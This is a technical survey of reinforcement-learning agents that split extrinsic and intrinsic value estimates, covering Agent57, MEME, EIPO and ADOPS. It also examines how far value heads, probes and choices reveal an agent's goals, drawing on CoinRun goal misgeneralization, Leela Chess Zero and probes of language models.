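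*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) presents MEME, a direct successor to Agent57 from DeepMind. It describes Agent57's split into two networks as a way to keep two sets of gradients from interfering. A gradient gives the direction to move each weight to reduce an error. If reducing the score error requires raising a shared weight and reducing the bonus error requires lowering it, the resulting compromise may suit neither. Kapturowski and colleagues expect this to happen where novelty and score are poorly aligned. Separate networks prevent it, but they require a lot of computation, and neither network can use basic visual features that the other has learned.

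MEME therefore returns to shared layers, with separate extrinsic and intrinsic heads on top. Agent57 corrects each value estimate towards its own return, while MEME corrects only their weighted sum towards the return of the mixture. The researchers chose this because the agent acts on the sum, and with neural networks, correcting the parts separately does not produce the same gradient as correcting the sum.

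The drawback is that the heads lose what the paper calls their "strict semantic meaning". Suppose the true returns in some state are 3 for the score and 10 for the bonus, and β is 0.3. The mixture is 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Heads that output 6 and 0 give the same sum, so MEME's training error is zero, whereas Agent57's training would correct both heads. The policy with β = 0 is an exception because its sum is the extrinsic output alone. For every other policy, the extrinsic head can forecast the score poorly even when the agent's total estimate is perfect.

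MEME keeps the Never Give Up bonus, the 32 policies and the bandit. It trains all 32 policies on every recorded game, not just the policy that played it, and divides each policy's errors by their typical size so that policies with large returns don't dominate. It also adds a policy head that learns to imitate the choices the action values imply. The agent chooses actions using this head instead of directly from the values, which smooths out rapid changes in which action has the highest estimate.

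MEME beat the human average on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed. So complete separation is not necessary, even on *Surround*, if other parts of the system keep training stable. Kapturowski and colleagues removed MEME's changes one at a time on eight games, with three runs per setting. Training on the combined sum improved efficiency on most of the games. Performance fell most when they removed a mechanism, unrelated to the split, that lets the agent learn from its newest estimates while ignoring updates that would move them too far.

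### Second value estimates in later agents

*When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) uses a second head without mixing the two rewards. Its agent, based on R2D2, switches between playing for score and playing for novelty, often several times within a game. In novelty mode, it takes the action with the highest value on the intrinsic head. Each head learns from its own best actions. This would risk the waiting trap if the agent added the two values, but it follows only one head at a time. Neither head predicts the reward the agent will actually collect, because each is trained as if the agent would stay in one mode.

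Pîslar and colleagues trained agents that pursued only the score, with and without an intrinsic head, and the learning curves differed. They suggest that the head gave the network an extra learning target, which shaped the layers it shares with the extrinsic head even though the agents never used its output to choose actions. They warn against comparing the two setups directly for this reason, and because the setups also differed in how they learned from recorded play.

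Later work has mostly changed other parts of these systems. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) keeps MEME as its base agent and replaces the bonus. *Adventurer* (2025) estimates separate advantages for the score and the bonus to make the bonus weight easier to adjust. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (2025) uses the family of mixture weights in teams of agents, and tests whether teammates should have different values of β or share a small one.

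Never Give Up is hard to reproduce because it has no official implementation. A reimplementation in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) earned no reward on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against the method, because the original agent trained for 35 billion frames, well over a hundred times as long.

*Q-OIL* (2026) divides the critic differently, for agents that learn while a person occasionally takes over the controls. A task critic learns from the task reward alone. An optimistic critic adds a bonus when the person intervenes, but uses the task critic's estimate of future value. The bonus therefore raises the value of those moments without spreading to earlier states. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every visited state in a navigation task, and the inflated values badly damaged performance. Agent57's intrinsic network is designed to pass its bonus back to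 earlier states, so that the agent can learn to head for an unseen room from many steps away.

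## Using the extrinsic value estimate to limit the bonus

A novelty bonus can make an agent worse at its task. In the two-door example, an agent trained with β = 1 goes right and collects 4 points, although the left door is worth 8.1. The conflict ends if the bonus fades, but by then the agent may have spent much of its training on the wrong route. The Never Give Up bonus also returns in every game.

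*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) tested PPO agents on 61 Atari games with and without the Random Network Distillation bonus. On *James Bond*, agents trained on score alone averaged 13,416 points, and agents with the bonus averaged 3,972. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average was 0.2 without the bonus and 2,280 with it. Across all the games, a run with the bonus beat a run without it 49% of the time, so on an unfamiliar game the bonus is about as likely to hurt as to help.

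An extrinsic value estimate can show when the bonus conflicts with the score, because it predicts future score and leaves out the bonus. Researchers have used such estimates to limit the bonus in three ways, which differ mainly in which policy's future score the critic predicts.

### A second policy trained only on the task

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decoupled RL, which trains two policies at once. The exploration policy plays the game and learns from the score plus a weighted bonus. The exploitation policy learns from the same recorded play, but only from the score, and its critic estimates that policy's extrinsic return. Never Give Up also trains a policy with no bonus, but all of its policies collect data, whereas in Decoupled RL only the exploration policy plays during training.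 The researchers test the exploitation policy.

The exploitation policy therefore has to learn from games that another policy played. One version corrects for this by weighting each action by the exploitation policy's probability of taking it, divided by the explorer's. Suppose the explorer goes left 10% of the time and the exploitation policy 50%. Each recorded left move then counts five times, and each right move counts 0.56 times. If the explorer goes left only once in a thousand moves, each left move counts 500 times, and the updates become erratic. Another version uses Q-learning, which needs no such correction because it computes its estimates as if the best next action will be taken.

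Schäfer and colleagues tested the design on two simple tasks. In DeepSea, the agent starts at the top left of a square grid and drops one row per step while moving left or right. It reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, only by moving right every time, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. On a 10 by 10 grid, random play succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. In Hallway, the agent walks along a corridor to a goal and earns a further point for every ten steps it stays there. In some versions the corridor continues past the goal, so a curious agent loses points by walking past it.

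The clearest benefit was robustness to the bonus weight. On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled agents came close to the best possible return at almost every weight tested from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, every agent was highly sensitive to the weight, and the decoupled ones were only slightly less so. On a few tasks, decoupled agents also reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes.

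The evidence for better scores is weaker. Averaged over training, a decoupled agent had the highest return outright on only two of eleven tasks. In the longest Hallway without extra corridor, an ordinary agent with a bonus averaged 1.16, while the best decoupled agent averaged 0.55. The Q-learning version did well on DeepSea but averaged about zero or less on every Hallway task.

Schäfer and colleagues attribute the instability to the two policies diverging. In one DeepSea task, drops in return tended to coincide with unstable importance weights. Penalizing the difference between the policies made returns steadier, but it also reduces the separation the design was meant to provide. Training the explorer on the bonus alone made the policies diverge further. The exploitation policy still solved the DeepSea task, even though the explorer never earned high returns, but it performed worse on a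 harder Hallway task.

### A constraint on lost score

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the bonus in the acting policy's training but adjusts its weight. Its goal is to find the policy with the highest mixture among those that earn as much score as the best score-only policy:

J_E(mixed policy) = the highest J_E of any policy

Here J_E is the expected extrinsic return from the start of the game. If training met this constraint exactly, the bonus would only affect the choice between policies with equal extrinsic return.

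Nobody knows the highest possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a reference policy on the score alone and uses it as the standard. It enforces the constraint through a number α, which is never negative. The mixed policy trains on the reward (1 + α)·e + i, so its mixture weight is β = 1/(1 + α). The program adjusts α by:

α ← α − step size × (estimated J_E of the mixed policy − J_E of the reference policy)

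If the mixed policy scores less than the reference policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it scores more, α falls.

At the two doors, a mixed policy with α = 0 goes right because the mixture is 10 on the right and 8.1 on the left. The reference policy goes left and scores 8.1, while the mixed policy scores 4. The program therefore raises α, and once α passes about 0.46, the mixture is higher on the left. Both policies then score 8.1, and α stops changing.

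Training alternates between two stages:

1. The reference policy plays. The program uses this play to raise the mixed policy's return, with the score weighted by 1 + α, relative to α times the reference policy's score. When this difference stops rising, the program updates α.
2. The mixed policy plays. The program uses its play to improve the reference policy's score, which lowers the same difference. When the difference stops falling, the first stage begins again.

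The paper's pseudo-code reverses the test for leaving the first stage, probably by mistake. In the second stage, the reference policy learns from the mixed policy's discoveries. If curiosity leads the mixed policy to a key, the reference policy can learn to fetch it, which raises the standard the mixed policy must meet. Each update uses one policy's play to approximate the other's, which works only while the two behave similarly.

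The choice of reference policy also changes what the extrinsic estimate means. In the game with a coin on the left and an unseen room on the right, an accurate extrinsic head in Random Network Distillation outputs 0 because the agent will skip the coin. EIPO's extrinsic critic predicts the score of the reference policy, which takes the coin, so it would output 1.

Over at least five runs per game, EIPO beat the score-only agent 65% of the time, with a confidence interval of 62% to 67%. These are average scores on four of the 61 games:

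| Game | Score only | Random Network Distillation | The same, with rescaled score rewards | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,799 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

The rescaled version divides the game's rewards by a running measure of how much they vary. EIPO does this too, and on *James Bond* rescaling alone recovered the whole loss. The constraint still helps, since EIPO beat the rescaled version in most comparisons across the 61 games. But it can also fail, as on *Gopher*, where EIPO scored less than the score-only agent and far less than plain Random Network Distillation.

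Chen and colleagues also looked at the 30 games on which the bonus helps, measuring each result as a multiple of the score-only agent's. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for plain Random Network Distillation. *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for about 95% of EIPO's mean, because the score-only agent averaged only 0.2 points there. The medians were 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for plain Random Network Distillation, so the constraint slightly reduced the bonus's benefit on a typical game of this kind.

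The constraint is less strict when the reference policy is worse. If neither policy scores anything, any behavior satisfies it. EIPO also can't switch the bonus off, since 1/(1 + α) never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues ran into this on *Enduro*, where EIPO performed poorly with a different bonus, based on errors in predicting the next state.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, changes the reference policy. Its method, HEPO, requires the agent to score at least as well as a policy trained on the *auxiliary* reward alone, and has both policies play in every round instead of taking turns. On 29 simulated robotics tasks with hand-designed auxiliary rewards, EIPO beat agents trained only on the task reward but not those trained only on the auxiliary reward, which HEPO beat 62% of the time.

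On *Montezuma's Revenge* with the Random Network Distillation bonus, HEPO outperformed EIPO and matched the 2018 agent's final score with a fifth of the frames. The new reference policy may explain part of this gain. A policy trained only on the score learns almost nothing on this game, so it is a weak baseline, whereas Burda and colleagues' bonus-only agents collected keys and opened doors. However, HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best possible score.

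### A veto by the critic

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, limit the bonus one action at a time. Their method, ADOPS, needs no reference policy. It compares an action's extrinsic action value Q_E with the extrinsic value V_E of the state, both for the current policy, and changes the bonus in two cases:

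- The action is worse than the policy's average for score, but the bonus makes it look at least as good overall. The program lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse overall.
- The action is at least as good as the policy's average for score, but looks worse overall because it leads to less novelty. The program raises the bonus until the action is level with the average.

In all other cases the bonus stays as it is. If F is the original bonus, the agent receives F + F₂, where:

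F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε) if Q_E < V_E

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F) if Q_E ≥ V_E

The margin ε is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. Apart from ε, the long expression equals −(A_E + A_I), the negative of the combined advantage, so adding it to the bonus brings the combined advantage to zero.

Take the earlier jump to the unfamiliar ledge, which has a bonus of 0.5 and lowers the extrinsic estimate from 3.0 to 2.9. Its extrinsic advantage is −0.103 and its intrinsic advantage is 0.688, so with equal weights PPO would encourage it. An agent with two value heads can estimate Q_E as the reward plus the discounted extrinsic value of the next screen, which here is 2.897. Because that is less than 3.0, the first formula applies:

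F₂ = −(−0.103 + 0.688) − ε = −0.585 − ε

The corrected bonus is about −0.085. The intrinsic advantage drops to 0.103, which cancels the extrinsic loss and leaves a sum of −ε. If the extrinsic estimate for the ledge had been 3.1, the jump would not have lowered the score, and the agent would have kept the whole bonus.

### What the theorem depends on

Forbes and colleagues prove that this correction leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the original bonus. The proof does not require the game to end, and the total intrinsic return may still depend on the agent's actions. An ideal version of the rule uses the values of policies that maximize score. Agents don't have those values, so the practical version uses the values of the current policy.

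In the game with the coin and the unseen room, suppose the agent always goes right, so that V_E = 0 and V_I = 2. Going right has an extrinsic action value of 0, which is no worse than the current average, so the practical rule leaves its bonus unchanged. The ideal rule would compare that value with 1, the score from taking the coin, and cut the bonus. Going left has an extrinsic advantage of 1 and an intrinsic advantage of −2, so the practical rule adds 1 to its bonus, which brings its total advantage to 0. Neither action then has an advantage over the other, so the update doesn't push the agent to switch.

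The theorem excludes this outcome by assuming that training settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if its action in one state can be changed so that the new action is at least as good as average under the old policy, and the old action is worse than average under the new policy. Always going right is unstable. Under a policy that always goes left, the rule cuts the room's bonus until going right is worse than average by ε. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learning method would find such a switch.

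That is a reasonable assumption for exact values, but the errors in a neural network's estimates would be far larger than the margin. If the agent sometimes goes left, the corrected advantages in this example are 0 for left and −10⁻⁷ for right. An agent that counts the extrinsic advantage twice, as Random Network Distillation does, would get a clearer signal. If it went left half the time, the combined advantages would be +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right.

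The veto also depends on the critic estimating a small difference correctly. If the extrinsic estimate for the ledge were 3.01 instead of the correct 2.9, Q_E would exceed 3.0, and the agent would keep the full bonus for a jump that lowers its score. When an action's outcome is partly random, an estimate from a single next screen can also be wrong by chance. Forbes and colleagues extend their result to approximate values, assuming that the training method converges and its errors are bounded.

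*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of this field, gives two cautions. First, a proof that the best policies remain the best under an added reward doesn't show that the reward helps an agent learn. Second, in an older family of methods called potential-based shaping, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the original task when the added reward depends on the learner's own changing value estimates. ADOPS has a different form and its own proof, but it also relies on estimates that change during training.

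The review also describes a different guarantee, which Lidayan and colleagues proved in 2025 for bonuses equal to the discounted change in some measure of the agent's experience so far. If that measure has an upper limit and never falls during training, its increases eventually become negligible, and the agent's score gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. This guarantee requires no veto, but it covers only bonuses of that form.

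### The test on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Forbes and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones that also aim to preserve the best policies. All the agents used PPO with the Random Network Distillation bonus and the 2018 settings for 32 parallel copies of the game. The main exception was that the researchers divided the game's rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping them, because clipping can itself change which policy is best.

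Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation adds the bonus to the reward during the game and subtracts all of it on the last step. Because of discounting, the subtraction has to be larger than the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of 2.7 after 100 steps and more than 10¹⁹ after 4,500 steps, the longest game allowed. The agent soon chose to stand still on every step and never scored. The method had worked on small tasks with at most 640 steps, where the penalty would reach about 620.

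Generalized Reward Matching can take each bonus back sooner, after a fixed delay. The shortest delay worked best, which meant the agent received each bonus and lost slightly more than that one step later. Both methods make the total future bonus independent of the agent's next actions, so the agent has little lasting reason to head for a distant room.

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls steadily, reaching zero by the halfway point of training in this test. Forbes and colleagues also tried ADOPES, a variant of their own method that starts with the full bonus and gradually phases in the correction F₂, because the critic's estimates are poor early in training.

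| Method | What happens to the bonus | Runs | Final score compared with plain Random Network Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation | Subtracted at the end of the game | 1 for each of two versions | Never scored |
| Generalized Reward Matching | Subtracted one step later | 10 for each of two versions | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031) |
| Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping | Faded to zero by halfway | 20 | Lower, not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
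| ADOPS | Corrected from the start | 20 | Higher on average, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | Correction phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

Plain Random Network Distillation also had 20 runs. All versions of the new method clearly beat Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (p < 0.0001). The advantage over plain Random Network Distillation is less certain, because the p-value of 0.038 is for the best of the three versions Forbes and colleagues tested, counting one that started with half the bonus. The evidence also comes from a single game.

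Fading the bonus worked well at first, but the agent's score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The version of ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than the other runs, so a smaller bonus was not the problem. Forbes and colleagues conclude that on this game the method can either preserve the best policies or make good use of the bonus, but struggles to do both.

They did not test why the score fell, but the game's widely spaced rewards may explain it. Without the bonus, the agent has no incentive to look for new rooms, and it has to maintain long routes using only the extrinsic head's predictions. ADOPES avoids the problem because it never removes the bonus completely. Late in training, the agent still receives it for an action unless the critic predicts that the action will lower the score.

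## What the value heads reveal about the agent's goal

Burda and colleagues call their agent's habit of playing with dangerous objects once it can't reliably collect more points "dancing with skulls." On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent played with skulls and laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly on *Pitfall!*.

Their tentative explanation is that dangerous positions are hard to get into, so they make up a smaller share of the agent's past experience than safe ones. The predictor would then have had less practice on those screens, so the bonus would stay higher.

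The agent also loses little by dying at this stage, because it gives up only the score it would have gone on to collect. Suppose a jump over the skull brings a bonus of 0.1 and kills the player one time in twenty, and the intrinsic estimate is about the same after a death as before it. With an extrinsic estimate of 3.0 and a weight of 2, the expected loss from dying is about 0.05 × 2 × 3.0 = 0.3, which exceeds the bonus, so training discourages the jump. Once the points have run out and the estimate has fallen to 0.05, the expected loss is about 0.005, and training encourages the jump.

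The bonus near the skull could also stay high for a reason unrelated to rarity. Burda and colleagues attribute prediction error to four causes, which are too little training data, randomness in the thing predicted, missing information or too simple a model, and a training process that fails to find the best predictor. Their frozen target network removes the randomness and the missing information, but the predictor may still be slow to fit some screens, however often the agent sees them. Burda and colleagues ran no experiment to separate this effect from rarity.

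Repeatedly jumping over a skull and standing still both score nothing, so an accurate extrinsic head outputs roughly zero in either case, and an observer who read only that head could not tell the two apart.

### From a forecast to a goal

Behavior like this invites a general argument about critics and goals:

1. Each value head learns to predict the return from one reward, for the current policy.
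2. Training pushes the policy towards a weighted mixture of the two returns.
3. In some situations, the action with the highest mixture is not the action with the highest extrinsic return.
4. So the extrinsic head's output need not reveal the outcome that the agent's behavior steers towards.

Random Network Distillation trains its policy on both extrinsic and intrinsic reward, while its extrinsic value head estimates only future extrinsic reward. Whether the two rewards conflict depends on the game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, fetching a key serves both, so the extrinsic head can look like a good guide to the agent's behavior for long stretches. It stops being a good guide when the agent passes up a coin to enter an unseen room, and the head correctly outputs 0 because the agent won't collect any extrinsic reward.

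The argument holds, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Burda and colleagues created the gap by training the policy on two rewards, and anyone who knows the weights can close it. For the jump to the unfamiliar ledge, PPO doubles the extrinsic advantage, adds the intrinsic one, and uses the sum to make the jump more likely. Observers would learn less from an agent with a single head for the combined reward, because they could not tell how much of its forecast was score.

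Random Network Distillation therefore shows that one value head reflects only part of the reward the policy was trained on. It is not evidence that an actor and its critic can learn to represent different outcomes. That would require the critic's combined output to assign the most value to an outcome other than the one the agent pursues, with no second reward to explain the difference.

### One reward, two different failures

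CoinRun is such a case, because the coin was the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The actor and the critic shared the layers that process the image. In training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it.

The researchers also examined the critic separately, feeding it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had also failed to pick it out.

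So far, the actor and the critic could have learned the same stand-in for the coin. To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. An actor heading for the same place would have stopped there or come back, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it. The actor's behavior fits "move right", while the critic's output fits "be at the wall". In training, moving right also led to the wall, so the reward didn't force the actor and the critic to learn the same goal.

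In a new situation, the critic's full output was a poor guide to what its own actor would do. Reweighting value heads could not fix this, because the agent had only one reward and one head. The mismatch is not enough to conclude that the critic has a goal of its own. The critic learned to predict reward, and in training, seeing the end wall meant that reward was close. Its predictions beyond the wall are guesses about scenes it never trained on.

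When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it.

Another of their tasks shows a different limit of value estimates. An agent in a maze collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and afterwards the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. In training, an accurate critic would have given a higher value to a state with an extra key, since every key opened a chest. A high value can therefore come from the reward itself or from a means to it, and we can't tell which from the value alone. The same ambiguity applies to the extrinsic head on *Montezuma's Revenge* when the player picks up a key.

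An agent with two heads can have both kinds of mismatch. The weighted sum of its heads' outputs recovers the training signal on familiar screens, but on new screens the heads and the actor may each be wrong in different ways.

### What actors and critics represent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that the actor and critic diverge because they need related but not identical features, the actor for choosing actions and the critic for predicting returns.

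*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) uses an assembly line to show that acting well and predicting return can require different information. The agent accepts or rejects parts and earns the same reward for each correct decision. It only has to know whether the current part is defective to act well, while the critic only has to know how many parts are left to predict the return of an agent that always decides correctly. A critic that kept only this number would predict perfectly, but you couldn't tell from it whether to accept the current part.

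The researchers compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share layers with agents that have two separate networks, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. The separate critic network carried 41% more information about future rewards than the shared network, and 35% more about which level the agent was in. The separate actor network carried 20% less information about the level than the shared network, and 23% more about which action had led from one moment to the next.

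Separating the actor and critic networks did not make them independent. The actor's network carried 37% more information about future rewards than the shared network, although it was not trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic's estimates affect the policy through the advantages, and the policy then visits situations that contain more of what the critic is learning to predict. The actor's network extracted about the same fraction of the available information as the shared network, but there was more of it on the screen. In an exploration agent, this would give each value head some effect on where the agent goes, beyond the effect of the reward it predicts, though Garcin and colleagues did not test agents with a novelty bonus.

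The chess program Leela Chess Zero is an unusually clear example of a policy and a value estimate that disagree. Its network has a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that predicts the result of the game. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers already favored the winning move but its final output chose another. In 97.0% of them, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's move. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the policy head chose a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

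Sandmann and colleagues selected positions where the policy head fails, so the 97% is not a general rate of disagreement. The policy head learns to match the moves favored by a search through possible continuations, and the value head learns from the result, but both serve the aim of winning. When the heads disagree in these positions, an observer who read the value head would know the better move but wrongly predict the policy head's choice. In normal use, the program runs a search that consults both heads, so the value head's estimates can correct that choice.

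Language models have no separate critic when people use them, but researchers have looked for value estimates inside them with *probes*, small models that learn to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate small grids, seeing only the neighboring cells and remembering the rest. A probe of a model's activity could usually identify the move that left the shortest remaining route. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

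This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers trained the probe on the right answers. It shows that the model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it to rate moves. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that shifting the activity along the direction the probe reads had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A shift based on how activity naturally changes when one action becomes better than another worked more reliably.

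Other results suggest that some value information does matter to the policy. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that it needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. When they switched off the top 1% in one layer at a time, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, but recall of facts hardly changed. Switching off random units left accuracy on the mathematics problems at 74.6%. The researchers call this preliminary, partly because the units they removed may simply have unusually large activations, so removing them would do damage for other reasons.

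If the finding holds up, a policy network can contain its own estimate of how well the agent is doing. Deleting a PPO agent's critic after training would remove the forecasts that an observer can easily read, but might leave others in the actor.

### Reading the two heads together

On familiar screens, the value heads are still informative if the observer knows how to combine them. This requires knowing at least the weight given to each head, which differs between versions of Random Network Distillation and from game to game in Agent57.

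The observer also needs the running estimate used to rescale the bonus throughout training. A raw prediction error of 0.2 becomes a bonus of 0.5 when that estimate is 0.4, and a bonus of 2.0 when it has fallen to 0.1.

The outputs of the two value heads are hard to compare because the heads use different discount factors. A steady reward of 0.01 per step gives a value of 10 at the extrinsic discount factor of 0.999 and a value of 1 at the intrinsic factor of 0.99, so the extrinsic value can be ten times the intrinsic one even when the agent receives both rewards at the same rate.

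With all of this in hand, the observer still has only the value of a state, and the policy's training depends on differences between actions. Consider an agent whose extrinsic and intrinsic rewards have weights of 2 and 1:

| Action | Extrinsic action value | Intrinsic action value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.1 | 50 | 56.2 |
| Right | 3.0 | 50 | 56.0 |

The extrinsic difference of 0.1 decides this agent's choice, because the intrinsic value is 50 whichever way it goes. The intrinsic value being much larger than the extrinsic value of 3 therefore doesn't show that novelty drives the agent. If the intrinsic value of going right were 50.3, the sum would be 56.3 and the agent would do better to go right. An error of less than 1% in the intrinsic head is enough to hide a real difference of this size or produce a false one.

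Random Network Distillation does not output action values, but an observer with a copy of the game could estimate them. The observer would save the game, try each action from that point, and, for each head, add the reward to the discounted value of the next screen. Each action needs several tries because the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. If the policy has settled on one action, that action's combined advantage is about zero, so the observer learns more from seeing which other actions are worse and whether they lose score or novelty.

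### Measuring which reward decides

The *influence* metric of MacGlashan and colleagues turns this comparison into a number. In its ideal form, the influence of a reward in some state is the distance between the best action and the action that would be best if that reward did not exist. Computing this would mean training a new agent without each reward, so the researchers take two shortcuts. They keep the value estimates for the current policy, and instead of searching for the best action they look at the direction in which a small training step would move the current one. With Q for the weighted total and Q₋ᵢ for the total without reward i, the influence is:

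Iᵢ = step size × ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

The symbol ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action. In the paper's tasks, the action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the force on each joint. Leaving out reward i removes wᵢQᵢ from the total, so the formula reduces to the step size times |wᵢ| times the steepness of Qᵢ's slope across actions. A value that is large but flat across actions has no influence, and the paper includes an example. Dividing each reward's influence by the sum over all rewards gives its share.

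For video games, where the actions are separate buttons instead of continuous forces, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing action probabilities. Suppose the agent in the table chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/0.1), so it goes left 88% of the time. Without the intrinsic reward, the gap between the actions' Q-values is still 0.2 and the probability stays at 88%, so the intrinsic reward has no influence. Without the extrinsic reward, the probability drops to 50%.

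MacGlashan and colleagues also used the metric to improve training. In the task where a simulated robot walks over obstacles, the penalty for falling had much more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. They inferred that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot then made significantly more progress early on.

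Using the current policy's values to judge the bonus's effect can mislead, though. In the two-door example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the player goes right for 4 points and novelty worth 6, although the left door is worth 8.1 points. If the player can also take 5 points and end the game one step before the doors, walking on is worth 3.6 points plus 5.4 in novelty, a total of 9.0, so the player walks on. Without the bonus, the current estimates give 3.6 for walking on and 5 for stopping, so the bonus seems to be the reason the player walks on. But a player retrained without the bonus would also walk on, then go left for 7.29 points, so the bonus affects only which door the player takes.

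Agent57 produces the action values that this metric needs, whereas Random Network Distillation would need the save-and-try procedure.

### What a high intrinsic value stands for

The intrinsic head estimates the predictor's future errors on the screens this policy will visit, divided by a running scale. When the intrinsic reward decides a choice, saying that the agent went exploring is therefore a broader claim than this estimate supports. How well the intrinsic bonus tracks what the agent could learn is a separate question.

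*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines it for several other bonuses, using the machine with the randomly changing display. The machine also has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice about whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off. Otherwise, the display keeps running and the agent never learns the answer.

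The paper compares policies by the records they produce. One policy explores better than another if its record can be converted into the kind of record the other would have produced, whatever the truth about the machine, but not the reverse. By this test, the inspecting agent explores better than the agent with the running display. It knows the rule behind the display, so it can simulate the display's output with the right probabilities, and it hears the alarm too. The agent with the running display can never reconstruct the missing answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it could still ring later.

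Despite this, every policy that maximizes the paper's count-based bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximizes a reward for surprising observations, at any discount factor below 1. An intrinsic value estimate for such a policy could be high and perfectly accurate even though the agent misses the only thing there was to learn.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs solves the alarm problem, but some versions fail elsewhere. For example, a reward that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities can be higher when the agent learns less. An agent might face 16 equally likely possibilities, which four yes-or-no answers would settle. It can get all four answers at once, or three of them one by one and never the fourth. Getting all four at once earns 15/16 for the true possibility and 15/16 for the others combined, or 1.875 in total. Getting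 three in sequence earns 1 for each answer, or 3 in total. A reward for the reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits, avoids this problem because all four answers earn 4 and three earn only 3.

These proofs concern policies that maximize each reward exactly, and they don't cover Random Network Distillation. Its bonus would fade as the predictor learned the few symbols this display can show, so the agent would probably not stay fixed on the display. The agent's behavior near the skulls is the closest thing to a test in a real game. If the bonus stays high there because those screens are rare or hard for the predictor to fit, the agent collects intrinsic reward by repeating a maneuver that teaches it little about the rest of the level. In that case, the intrinsic head correctly predicts this reward.

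### Reading goals from choices

An agent's choices in new situations are the most direct evidence of how its goal carries over to them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a large scale without examining a critic. They used PPO to train agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then trained on a second object. After training, the researchers put two objects in each maze, often ones the agent had never encountered, and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

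The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than color.

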